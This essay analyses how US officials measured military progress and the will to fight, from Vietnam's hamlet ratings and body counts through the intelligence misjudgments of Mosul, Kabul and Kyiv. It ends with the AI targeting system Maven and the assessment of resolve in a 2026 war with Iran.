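The system was better in one respect than what it replaced. Advisers had previously written narrative reports, and intelligence reports could run to hundreds of pages, so commanders seldom read them. Many advisers were also prejudiced. A RAND study from the mid-1960s found that they tended to call their Vietnamese counterparts lazy or devious. The designers hoped that standard questions would leave less room for such opinions.

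### The scores before and after Tet

In late January 1968 Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme, announced that about 67 per cent of South Vietnam's people lived in relatively secure places. A week later, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked Saigon and most of the provincial capitals.

| Date | Share of population rated relatively secure |
|---|---|
| January 1968, before the offensive | about 67% |
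| After the first attacks | about 60% |
| End of 1968 | about 76% |
| Early 1970 | about 93% |

The system gave no warning of the offensive, and it was not designed to. It rated conditions in hamlets, while the attackers gathered elsewhere and struck towns. The fall of about seven points reflected real losses in the countryside, which government troops had left to defend the towns.

The later rise was partly real too, because the Viet Cong lost many of their best fighters in 1968 and the government moved back into the villages. But the communists won in 1975 by invading with a regular army, and much of the South Vietnamese army disintegrated. A score for guerrilla activity in hamlets could be accurate and still be a poor guide to Hanoi's resolve or the will to fight of Saigon's soldiers. American aid had also shrunk by then, so the collapse can't be attributed to a lack of will alone.

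Refugees could raise the national figure without any hamlet becoming safer. Suppose 60 of every 100 people live in secure places and 40 do not. If bombing drives 10 of the 40 into a camp beside a town, the secure share rises to 70 per cent, although those 10 people may now hate the government. By late 1967 American operations had made about three million South Vietnamese homeless. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) concludes that the system could not adequately capture refugee movement, yet considerably influenced strategic and political decisions.

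### What later research found in the data

The military redesigned the system after Tet. From 1970 a computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security rating from 1 to 5, using Bayes' rule, which updates a probability from new evidence. To take invented figures, suppose a hamlet is equally likely to be secure or insecure, and guerrillas collect taxes in 60 per cent of insecure hamlets and 10 per cent of secure ones. A report of tax collection then raises the probability that the hamlet is insecure from 50 per cent to 60 / (60 + 10), or 86 per cent.

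The computer had to round each hamlet's rating to a whole number before anyone could read it, so a 3.49 appeared as a 3 and a 3.51 as a 4. Dell and Querubin (2016), in *Bombing the Way to State-Building*, recovered the unrounded ratings and compared hamlets on either side of the rounding points. Those just below a rounding point were significantly more likely to be bombed in the next quarter, although the two groups had been alike in every way the researchers could observe. This is unusually direct evidence that the printed ratings influenced bombing decisions.

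Bombing made matters worse by the Americans' own standard. In the bombed hamlets, more people joined the Viet Cong, attacks increased, schools were more likely to close and local tax collection fell. The lower security then reduced the next quarter's rating, which made further bombing more likely. Planners may have read the rating correctly as a sign of where the Viet Cong were strong, but it did not measure how bombing would affect that strength.

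Dell and Querubin also compared two neighboring regions, one commanded by the Marines and the other by the Army. The Marines had put more effort into health care, schooling and living among villagers. Hamlets just on the Marines' side of the boundary suffered fewer attacks, and people in the Marines' region thought better of their government. The samples near the boundary were small, and the two commands differed in other ways too.

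The data had some value as a record of the war. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, found that killings of civilians depended on how much control each side had over an area, as theories of civil war predict. Scores that advisers had made up would be unlikely to show this pattern. The redesigned ratings were also harder to rig than the earlier letter grades, because advisers answered 169 questions and could not see the unrounded result.

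### Body counts

The army's best-known measure was the number of enemy dead. American commanders hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, and the count seemed to show how close they were. The count was also a target, because an officer's reputation could depend on it.

Gallitelli reports that units exaggerated enemy deaths and played down their own losses to please their superiors. *The War Managers*, by the retired general Douglas Kinnard, includes a survey of American generals who had served in Vietnam. Only 2 per cent considered the body count a valid measure of progress, and about 61 per cent said that units often inflated it. The historian Guenter Lewy reports in *America in Vietnam* (1978) that Defense Department officials thought the figures should be reduced by about 30 per cent.

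Captured weapons offer a rough check on body counts. During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division claimed nearly 10,900 enemy dead but captured only about 750 weapons, or one for every 14 or 15 bodies. The Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation had caused between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. In such cases the number of dead may have been accurate but included civilians counted as enemy, an error that recounting the bodies would not have revealed.

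The total American body count may have been more accurate than many of the battle reports behind it. In 1995 the Vietnamese government put the communist side's military dead at 1.1 million for the whole war, more than the Americans had claimed to have killed. But that figure covers more years and includes people who died of disease or under bombing, where no American could count them, so it does not show that the reports from particular battles were accurate.

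Units differed in their incentives and opportunities to exaggerate body counts, so commanders could not correct the total by a fixed proportion or trust the trend. A rising count could mean harder fighting, more dead civilians or more exaggeration. Some officers may have mistaken the count for the goal (surrogation), while others knew it was not the goal and reported what their superiors wanted. The generals' answers suggest that many knew the difference.

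Even an accurate count of enemy losses would not have shown how many more the enemy was willing to accept. McNamara's own analysts pointed this out in 1967, using counts as their evidence. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, argued from records of firefights that the enemy started most of them and could therefore control its losses. If losses rose too high, it could fight less often and wait.

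### What reached McNamara

By 1966, according to Belcher, many officials in Washington already doubted the body count. In August the CIA sent McNamara *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist*, a long study he had requested. It found that the military pressure then planned was unlikely to break the communists' will. McNamara asked to speak to one of the CIA's specialists and met George Allen, who later worked on the hamlet system. Allen advised him to stop the build-up of American troops, halt the bombing of the North and negotiate.

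On 14 October, McNamara wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon. "Enemy morale has not broken," he reported, adding that pacification had if anything gone backwards. He was commissioning the Hamlet Evaluation System that same month, so he had not overlooked resolve when he asked for more numbers.

Other studies of morale misled officials. From 1964, RAND researchers interviewed prisoners and defectors to study Viet Cong motivation and morale. The first team, led by John Donnell and Joseph Zasloff, described a disciplined and dedicated movement. Leon Gouré, who then took over the project, told officials that American air power and artillery were wearing down the guerrillas' morale. Officials in Washington welcomed this, and McNamara increased the project's funding. Konrad Kellen, who later studied the interviews at RAND, concluded that American pressure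 had made little difference to the enemy's motivation.

The disagreement arose partly from who was interviewed. Defectors were less committed than those who stayed, which biased the interviews in the opposite direction from those with fighters in Iraq, and prisoners had reason to please their captors. Analysts could interpret such interviews either way, and officials could choose the interpretation that suited the policy.

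Information about motives seldom mattered to officers lower in the chain of command. David Marr, a historian who had been a Marine intelligence officer, recalled that his colonel wanted to know which village the enemy was in, whether they had guns big enough to threaten aircraft, and what the weather would be. He did not ask why the guerrillas fought. These questions were reasonable for planning the next day's flights, but the answers could not help anyone judge how long the war would last.

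American troop numbers kept rising, to more than half a million in 1968. Johnson had heard that the enemy's morale was holding, but he also feared the political consequences of losing South Vietnam. Evidence on morale had been collected and analyzed, and at least one senior official believed the findings, but they were not enough to stop the buildup. A better index of morale would not obviously have changed that.

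### The McNamara fallacy

The phrase "McNamara fallacy" comes from Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster. Stavrow's *The McNamara Fallacy* quotes his 1972 version, which has four steps. People measure what is easy to measure, ignore the rest or give it an arbitrary number, presume that the rest is unimportant, and finally say that it does not exist, a step Yankelovich called "suicide".

The management writer Charles Handy later popularised the idea (Kelleher, 2021, *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*). Most readers now associate the name with Vietnam, but Yankelovich may have been thinking of the car industry. According to a reader's comment on the website Sketchplanations, an article he published in the trade magazine *Sales Management* in November 1971 drew on his work with Ford while McNamara was there, though the comment alone does not prove this.

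Yankelovich's steps describe the war only in part. The Hamlet Evaluation System gave popular support a somewhat arbitrary letter grade, which fits the warning about artificial numbers. But McNamara's memo to Johnson and his request for a study of the enemy's will are inconsistent with the claim that he thought hard-to-measure factors did not exist. In 1995 he wrote that the war had been "wrong, terribly wrong", although Gallitelli notes that critics found the regret late and limited. His private doubts weaken the argument that data blinded him, though they strengthen the criticism of him as a statesman because he kept defending the war in public.

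The part of the idea most useful for judging decision aids is the step from finding a factor hard to measure to treating it as unimportant, as the earlier lasso example showed.

### Andrew Marshall and net assessment

Andrew Marshall, an economist at RAND, criticised simple measures of power during the war. In a 1966 paper, *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, he argued that analysts had not yet faced the conceptual difficulties of measuring military power and needed to study how rival military organisations behave. In 1973 he became the Pentagon's first Director of Net Assessment. The Department of Defense (2026) lists him in the post until January 2015, under eight presidents.

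Net assessment is a long-range comparison of rival powers that covers organisation, doctrine and perception as well as weapons. It grew partly out of dissatisfaction with the systems analysis of McNamara's Pentagon. A systems analyst typically fixes a goal, such as destroying a given set of targets, and compares the cost of different ways to reach it. Marshall wanted to know how the competition would develop over years as each side, with its own habits and fears, reacted to the other. His office aimed to diagnose the problem and left the choice of weapons to others.

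Marshall's work on the Soviet Union's economic burden shows how this differed from counting tanks. The burden is the share of a country's output that goes on its military:

burden = military spending / national output

American analysts could count Soviet missiles from satellites, but Soviet budgets were secret and Soviet prices were a poor guide to cost. In the early 1970s the CIA estimated that defence took roughly 6 to 8 per cent of Soviet GNP. In 1976 it raised the estimate to about 11 to 13 per cent. Marshall thought even the higher figure was too low, because the CIA was probably overestimating the size of the Soviet economy and some of the costs of military power lay outside the defence budget.

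Both mistakes make the burden look lighter. The table uses invented figures and sets American output at 100.

| Assumption | Soviet output | Military spending | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger economy, defence budget only | 55 | 7 | 13% |
| Smaller economy, defence budget only | 35 | 7 | 20% |
| Smaller economy, hidden costs included | 35 | 9 | 26% |

The Soviet forces are the same size in the first two rows, so they would look equally strong in a count of weapons. But a government that spends a fifth or a quarter of the country's output on them has less room to sustain the effort. The burden is therefore evidence about one part of resolve, how much a leadership is already bearing and how much more it could bear.

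Marshall combined this with the study of Soviet perceptions and organisations. Soviet leaders had a very long border to defend, remembered the German air attacks of 1941, and had a separate air defence branch in their armed forces. They spent heavily on defences against bombers. A systems analyst who compared bombers and missiles by targets destroyed per dollar might well have given up the bombers. Marshall's approach gave a reason to keep them, because they led Moscow to spend money on radars and interceptors that it might otherwise have spent on weapons for attack.

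Later evidence supports Marshall's view that the CIA underestimated the military's share of Soviet output. Mikhail Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the military had taken about 20 per cent of national output, well above the CIA's 1976 figure. Economists still dispute the true share, because no one can say with confidence what Soviet output was worth. The correction came from better estimates of each quantity in the calculation, not from giving up on numbers.

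### A record that is hard to score

Marshall's office described trends over decades and seldom stated probabilities, so its work can't be graded with the Brier scores used in forecasting tournaments. An assessment can also change what it describes. If the Pentagon responds to a warning that an American advantage will disappear, the advantage may survive and the warning will look wrong.

Secrecy makes the task harder. The New York Times (2025) quotes the political scientist Eliot Cohen, who wrote that many of the office's studies were highly classified and that some went to "only one or two consumers". The public therefore mostly sees the studies that someone chose to praise. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) credits the office with foreseeing China's military challenge several decades early, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of about $20 million.

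One published forecast had more mixed results. In 1988 a working group that Marshall chaired with the economist Charles Wolf projected the world's economies and armed forces to 2010. The group correctly expected China to become one of the largest economies, but it also expected the Soviet Union still to exist. Marshall had argued for years that Moscow was overburdened, and he had good evidence of the strain, but that evidence did not show when the state would collapse.

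A fair test of the office's work would need its whole archive, including the forgotten studies. Without knowing the outcomes, researchers could pick out the claims in each study that later events could prove wrong. They could then compare the accuracy of those claims with that of simple extrapolations from the same date. No one appears to have done this, so the office's reputation rests on its known successes and the testimony of people who worked with it.

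### After the March 2025 order

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. Breaking Defense obtained the memo, which reassigned all the staff and cancelled related contracts (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). Bertuca (2025) reported the same day, in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, that the Pentagon's spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to match its priorities. Yang (2025) warned in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term concerns and weaken its analysis of Chinese strategy.

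The Pentagon did not abandon the work entirely. Its budget request for 2026, released that June, included about $3.5 million for one of the office's research programmes, according to HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form, with a smaller budget. The Defense Department's June 2026 list of senior officials still shows the director's post as abolished and names no successor to James Baker, who held it until the day of the order. The restored office therefore seems to lack the direct line to the Secretary that Marshall had for four decades.

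## Intelligence estimates of Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine

American officials continued to misjudge how armies would fight after Vietnam. In June 2014, Iraqi troops abandoned Mosul, one of the country's largest cities, to a much smaller force from Islamic State, a jihadist group that then held parts of Syria and Iraq. Officials later blamed this surprise, like those in Kabul in 2021 and Kyiv in 2022, on misjudging the will to fight, but some of the troop counts were also wrong.

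| | Mosul, June 2014 | Kabul, August 2021 | Kyiv, February–March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American estimate | No public forecast that the garrison would flee | Government would last 6 to 12 months after the US withdrawal | City would fall in 3 or 4 days |
| Forces on paper | About 25,000 Iraqi soldiers and police, against perhaps 2,000 attackers | About 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police, against about 75,000 Taliban | About 197,000 active Ukrainian troops, against 150,000 or more Russians near the border |
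| Forces that fought | At most 10,000 were present, and most fled | One army corps in seven was still fighting when the president fled | Ukrainians fought on, outnumbered 12 to 1 north of the city |
| Result | City fell within a week | Kabul fell two weeks before the withdrawal ended | Russia left the Kyiv area by early April |

### Mosul and Ramadi

In February 2014 Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told Congress that Islamic State would probably try to take territory in Iraq that year. But James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the columnist David Ignatius that September that he had not foreseen the Iraqi army's collapse. He said such a forecast depended on predicting the will to fight, which he called "an imponderable".

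The agencies' estimates of the Iraqi army do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check which indicators they used. The troop numbers, however, were unreliable. Lieutenant General Mahdi al-Gharawi, who commanded the forces around Mosul, told Reuters later in 2014 that he had close to 25,000 soldiers and police on paper but actually had 10,000 at best. Gharawi was defending his own record, but in November Iraq's prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, announced that an inquiry had found 50,000 "ghost soldiers", men who were on the payroll but did not serve, in four divisions. If Gharawi was right and there were 2,000 attackers, the defenders outnumbered them by at most 5 to 1, instead of more than 12 to 1. Even with that smaller advantage, much of the defeat would still have to be explained by morale and leadership.

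Ramadi, a city west of Baghdad, fell in May 2015. The Washington Examiner's *After embarrassing miscues, US seeks better ways to predict will to fight* recounts that Defense Secretary Ash Carter said the Iraqis had "vastly outnumbered" their opponents and had shown "no will to fight". He gave no figures, and Iraqi Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi objected. Iraqi forces had held on in Ramadi for more than a year, and a State Department official said that the final assault used about 30 vehicle bombs, some as powerful as the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb. Carter inferred the soldiers' lack of will from the defeat itself, so his explanation of the defeat was circular.

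### Kabul

Senator King recalled a forecast of six months or a year at a May 2022 hearing (*Senate Hearing 117-960*). That forecast already implied Afghan defeat, so the largest error was in the speed. The intelligence agencies had also concluded in April 2021 that Afghan forces were suffering setbacks and that the Taliban were confident of winning, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) by SIGAR, the US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction.

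In the summer of 2021, President Joe Biden defended the withdrawal from Afghanistan by comparing 300,000 well-equipped Afghans, with an air force, to about 75,000 Taliban. His figure included the police. In January, Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, had put the army's real fighting strength at about 96,000, against about 60,000 full-time Taliban fighters. That reduced the government's advantage from 4 to 1 to 1.6 to 1. Schroden also compared the two sides' money, outside support, tactics and cohesion, and concluded that the Taliban would have a slight but growing advantage once the Americans left. His public assessment correctly identified the stronger side seven months early, although it did not forecast a collapse within days.

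The force was also less experienced than its size suggested. SIGAR reports that the army lost about a third of its members every year. If everyone was equally likely to leave, only about 30 per cent of those serving at any time would remain three years later. The United States also spent around $300 million a year on salaries for police officers whose existence nobody could verify.

The Taliban took 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces in ten days. There seems to be no count of how many soldiers fought, but by 15 August, when President Ashraf Ghani fled, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The 215th Corps, in Helmand, fought for two more days, until it received an order to stop.

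The case that officials ignored the will to fight is strongest for the US military's ratings of Afghan units. SIGAR found that until 2010 the ratings covered only inputs and outputs, which hid the effects of poor leadership and corruption. Later versions relied on advisers to assess their own work or write narratives about it, which made the ratings vulnerable to confirmation bias. In 2010 the military renamed the lowest grade from "ineffective" to "established". As with Vietnam's hamlet scores, pressure to show progress distorted judgements as well as counts. But it is unclear whether the intelligence analysts who estimated that the Afghan government had 6 to 12 months left relied on these ratings.

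Analysts also had fewer ways to observe morale by then. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in September 2021 that the military had withdrawn its advisers from Afghan units about three years earlier. He said intelligence analysts could count trucks and guns from afar but could not measure "the human heart with a machine".

Even an accurate estimate of Afghan forces' morale in 2019 would have been out of date by 2021. In 2019, American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes to support those forces. Washington cut the strikes back sharply after signing an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020, and in May 2021 it began withdrawing the contractors who kept the Afghan air force flying. Units ran short of ammunition, food and water because aircraft had carried much of their supply. General Sami Sadat, who had commanded the 215th Corps, told SIGAR that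 after the agreement the average soldier went into "survival mode" and became open to deals with the enemy. A resident of Takhar province said local forces there had fought for 40 days without help from Kabul before the provincial capital fell.

The soldiers' will therefore depended partly on American support, and analysts had to predict how their will would change when that support ended. VOA reported that SIGAR, in its interim report, called the decision to withdraw the single most important factor in the collapse. SIGAR's evidence was limited because the Defense and State Departments denied it access to their staff. It relied heavily on interviews with former officials, and the Afghans among them had reason to blame Washington. The Defense Department also disputed some of the conclusions.

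### Kyiv

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, US officials suggested to journalists that 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers would die, according to *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024). By August 2023 US officials put the Russian dead at 120,000. The officials who made the forecast presumably expected a short war, and that expectation was the main mistake.

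Berrier, the DIA's director, told the Armed Services Committee that senior analysts had based their view on "the correlation of forces", meaning the balance between the two sides. But troop counts alone did not clearly indicate a quick Russian victory. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation, put Ukraine's active forces at about 197,000, more than the roughly 150,000 Russians that Estonian intelligence counted. Luttwak's forecasts showed that someone who looked only at the size of the Russian force could conclude it was too small to conquer the country. The analysts must also have assumed that the Russians would fight much better or that the Ukrainians would stop fighting early.

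Russia had an advantage of about 12 to 1 north of Kyiv because Ukrainian commanders had expected the main attack in the Donbas region in the east and thought the build-up in the north was a diversion. Russia wasted this advantage through poor planning. Some soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade, and Gustafson and colleagues report that Russian forces had supplies for only about four days, limited their artillery and air strikes to spare buildings, and failed to destroy Ukraine's air defences before landing troops at Hostomel airport.

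Those mistakes came partly from Russia's own misjudgement of Ukraine's will to fight. Before the invasion, Russian intelligence had studied attitudes in Ukraine and found discontent with the political order, which Putin seems to have read as proof that Ukrainians would not resist. Ukrainian determination therefore helped both in the fighting itself and because Russia had not planned for it. If the Russian army had expected hard resistance, it might have brought more supplies and used more firepower, and the same determination might not have saved Kyiv.

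Leadership and Western help mattered too. Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, although US officials had reportedly offered to evacuate him, whereas Ghani had left Kabul without telling his political allies. Ukrainian troops had received years of Western training, and British anti-tank missiles arrived before the invasion. The low estimate of Ukraine's chances may have limited this help, and less aid can make a predicted defeat more likely. The Washington Examiner reports that the United States hesitated to send advanced weapons because it feared that Russia would capture them.

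### Left out or judged wrongly?

A forecast can be wrong because the analyst left out the will to fight or because the analyst misjudged it, and the error alone does not show which happened. Berrier's testimony supports both explanations. In March 2022 he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the Ukrainians had not been as ready as he thought they should be. "Therefore, I questioned their will to fight," he said, calling this a bad assessment on his part. In May he replied to King that the assessments had covered capacity and had never found will lacking. *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, 2022) describes this as Berrier distancing his own view from the community's. Both statements can be true if the agencies' written assessments did not address Ukraine's will to fight, even though Berrier had already formed an opinion about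 it.

According to his March statement, Berrier wrongly inferred from Ukraine's poor preparation that its will to fight was weak. But the poor preparation had another cause. Zelensky and his circle doubted that Russia would invade, and they played down the warnings to prevent panic and protect the economy. Ukraine's commander-in-chief wanted to mobilise faster, but political obstacles prevented him. Someone who knew this should have treated the slow preparation as weak evidence about whether Ukrainians would fight.

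The May statement describes an omission, but a forecast that a city will fall in three or four days almost certainly depends on some assumption about the defenders' will to fight. If analysts had assumed that every Ukrainian soldier would fight to the end, they would probably have expected a longer battle, even against a much stronger army. Officials had also discussed the subject. Merchant and Lee report that in a private briefing weeks before the invasion, someone asked whether Zelensky was more like Winston Churchill or Ashraf Ghani.

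There was evidence that Ukrainians would resist. They had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east for eight years, civilians in Kharkiv were training for guerrilla war, and US agencies had seen private polls that suggested strong support for resistance. If analysts gave this evidence little weight, the problem was their judgement rather than missing data. They had some reason to distrust the polls, since Afghans had been more likely than Ukrainians to say they would fight for their country, but eight years of fighting was better evidence than any survey.

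Former officials disagree about whether the agencies knew how weak the Russian army was. Berrier said that they had not seen its "hollow force" from the inside. Robert Ashley, who ran the DIA before him, told Merchant and Lee that "we knew all of those things existed", meaning problems such as low morale, drug and alcohol abuse, and the lack of sergeants. By his account, the agencies had the facts but did not foresee how the problems would compound one another. Sue Gordon, a former deputy director of national intelligence, suggested that analysts may have relied too much on counting Russia's equipment. The critics give the same explanation, but much of what the equipment counts left out was skill and organisation rather than will, as Biddle would expect.

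Uneven intelligence collection also played some part. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told the May hearing that the United States probably had more insight into the Russian side than the Ukrainian side. Intelligence agencies have strong reasons to study an opponent, and may know less about a friendly army even when the war's outcome depends on its resistance.

Gustafson and colleagues raise another possible cause, that analysts who had been too optimistic about Afghanistan overcompensated by being too pessimistic about Ukraine. If so, analysts did consider the will to fight in 2022 but relied too heavily on a single recent case.

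Assessments that took will into account also failed in earlier wars. Connable describes how German intelligence officers mistook French troop rotations for desertions before the Battle of Verdun in 1916, and how their commander expected that a quick defeat would break France. General Creighton Abrams called South Vietnam's 18th Division "miserable" in 1968, but in 1975 it held off a force three times its size near the town of Xuan Loc.

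CNN's *US Intelligence community launches review following Ukraine and Afghanistan intel failings* reported that a small intelligence bureau in the State Department had assessed Ukraine's ability to resist more accurately than the wider intelligence community, but that its view did not override the community's. The journalist Dylan Matthews later reported in Vox that the bureau had drawn on its own opinion polls in Ukraine, which suggests that evidence about the will to fight was available and useful. But several agencies were making estimates, and one could have come closest by luck. The assessment isn't public, so nobody outside government can check its reasoning.

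### Why a list of failures cannot give a rate

Christopher Lawrence of The Dupuy Institute responded to news of the 2022 review with *Intelligence Failures*, which lists earlier failures including the casualty forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War, the fall of the Soviet Union, Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction and the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing. Readers suggested others when he asked what he had forgotten.

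Several of these failures, such as the estimate of Iraq's weapons, have little to do with the will to fight. Even a list limited to misjudgments of will would not show how often estimates fail, because it leaves out the accurate ones. Ten failures in 60 years would be a terrible record out of 20 comparable estimates but a good one out of 500.

Nor can the list show whether leaving will out caused the failures. Suppose the agencies made 120 estimates, with these invented results.

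| | Estimates that held | Estimates that failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will left out | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Will considered | 16 | 4 | 20% |

Estimates that took will into account failed at the same rate as those that left it out. But an investigator who studied only the 24 failures would find that 20 of them, or 83 per cent, had left will out, and might conclude that the omission caused the failures. Legislators demand reviews after a surprise but seldom after a correct forecast, so the public record consists mostly of failures.

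Estimates based on material evidence proved correct in several recent cases, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine. CSIS's *Lessons from The Intelligence Community’s Annual Threat Assessment* records that in January 2022 the US intelligence community assessed that Russia was preparing to attack and had well over 100,000 troops near the border. Satellite images of supporting units and reports of blood supplies moving to the border strengthened the case. French military intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and so expected Moscow to choose another option. The Americans correctly predicted the invasion but misjudged its cost, which the French had judged correctly.

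Another example is Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. A secret American assessment from that February, leaked in April, predicted only "modest territorial gains" because Ukraine was short of trained troops and supplies. The prediction was right, although few people by then doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight. Material strength also prevailed in Mosul, where a much larger Iraqi force with American air support took nine months in 2016 and 2017 to recapture the city from Islamic State fighters, many of whom were ready to die. Azerbaijan, which spent roughly three times as much on its armed forces as Armenia, won their 2020 war in 44 days.

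These examples are selected too, so they can't be used to estimate a rate either. They show only that counting weapons, troops and supplies sometimes gives the right answer even when the weaker side is determined.

At the May 2022 hearing, Senator Tom Cotton argued that motivated Ukrainians would gain the advantage over unmotivated Russians as long as Western support continued. Berrier answered that if Russia mobilised, thousands more soldiers would bring "mass", even if they were poorly trained. Without mobilisation, he expected a stalemate and did not foresee a breakthrough by either side. Later events supported each forecast at different times. Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv that September, which supported Cotton. Russia then called up about 300,000 reservists, and Ukraine's counteroffensive the next year gained little ground, which supported Berrier.

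### The review and the new method

Haines told the May 2022 hearing that the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US agencies, was reviewing how the agencies judged the will and capacity to fight. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent a classified letter questioning the methods behind the estimates of Afghanistan and Ukraine. Merchant and Lee report that the review had begun before the letter arrived.

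Clapper, by then retired, had dealings with the review's working group and said on a podcast that its members were "not having a lot of success". He classed the will to fight as a mystery, which nobody can know in advance, rather than a secret, which spies can discover. He advised attaching heavy caveats to such estimates, according to the Washington Examiner. The review's findings do not appear to be public.

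The clearest sign of a change in method came in November 2024, when Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, then the DIA's director, said the agency had built a "will to fight" methodology that used all its sources of intelligence (Breaking Defense, *After US underestimated Ukraine, DIA developed 'will to fight' analysis*, 2024). The agency had applied it to several militaries, including China's. Kruse did not reveal the conclusion about China, describe the factors the methodology covers or say how the DIA weighs them. He also did not say whether the DIA had used the models of will that RAND had published six years earlier.

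Kruse also said that the United States had misjudged the quality of Russian equipment, the training of individual soldiers, and how willingly the Russian military shared information internally. A method that measures only the will to fight would not catch those errors. The DIA has published no forecasts made with the new method, so outsiders cannot compare its accuracy with the old method's.

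## AI decision aids in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and President Donald Trump expected a short war. American forces used AI to find and rank targets on a larger scale than any army had before. Nine months later Iran's government was still in power and still attacking ships, and some commentators said that AI had misled American leaders about how much Iran would endure. The public evidence for that claim is thin. It better supports the criticism that the main AI system was assigned to find targets but not to judge resolve.

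### What Maven takes in and puts out

The Maven Smart System is a software platform that the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added many more. The sources relevant to targeting include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents.

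Image-recognition models mark possible targets on live video with a yellow box, and an analyst checks the label. The user then picks a target, and the software proposes aircraft or weapons that could hit it, comparing them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Officers used to do this work across eight or nine separate systems.

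Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, lets users question all this material in ordinary language. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that commanders can ask for lists of particular kinds of target, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. The combined system can also review damage reports after an attack.

Maven supports decisions about what to hit, in what order and with which weapon. A person, usually a three-star commander, still approves each target, the retired general Jack Shanahan said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. For targets that appear suddenly, the process can take a few minutes.

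Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all, given its political consequences. Maven drafted legal justifications for strikes in Iran, which helps with the legal question, but a strike's effect on the enemy's resolve is part of the policy question.

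### Thirteen thousand targets

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The war begins, and US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours |
| Late March | The total passes 11,000 after 29 days |
| Early April | The total passes 13,000 after 38 days, and a ceasefire follows |
| 17 June | Iran and the United States agree to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and negotiate for 60 days |
| July | Iran has resumed its attacks on ships, and US forces bomb the area around the strait for two weeks |
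| 17 August | The 60 days end without a nuclear agreement |
| Late November | Talks have stalled and both sides are still carrying out strikes |

The Pentagon's count was about 11,000 after 29 days, as quoted in Axios' *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran* (2026). Some accounts give 13,000 for the first month, but that figure covers 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

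The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day over those 38 days. Maven with Claude could reportedly handle 5,000 a day, so the speed of finding and processing targets probably did not limit the campaign. The pace fell from 1,000 on the first day to roughly 360 a day over the next four weeks and 220 a day after that.

In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the White House that the targets designated for the two-week campaign around the Strait of Hormuz were mostly exhausted (Axios, *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing*, 2026). About 20 per cent of the targets designated for the original operation remained unstruck. Cooper said the bombing had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships but that there was no point in continuing it, and Trump paused the strikes. Knowing that his target list was running out, Cooper could see that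 more bombing would achieve little.

In mid-November, *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) described both governments as acting as if time was on their side. That makes the war partly a contest of resolve, which a count of targets struck does not measure.

### The task nobody set

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems are mainly meant to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. They don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. In his view, leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised.

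A model can underweight resolve only if it has a variable for resolve or predicts an outcome that resolve could affect. A system that ranks missile batteries by importance produces a list of targets rather than a forecast of the war. Even a perfect ranking would not predict whether Iran will give in, and giving morale more weight would not change that. Someone would have to give the system a different task.

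The gap matters most when strikes change the enemy's resolve. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and is willing to use 30 per cent of them against ships. Bombing destroys half the launchers but convinces its leaders that they have nothing left to lose, so they use 80 per cent of what remains. The number in use rises from 30 to 40, even though every strike succeeded. An accurate measure of the leaders' resolve taken before the war would have missed the change.

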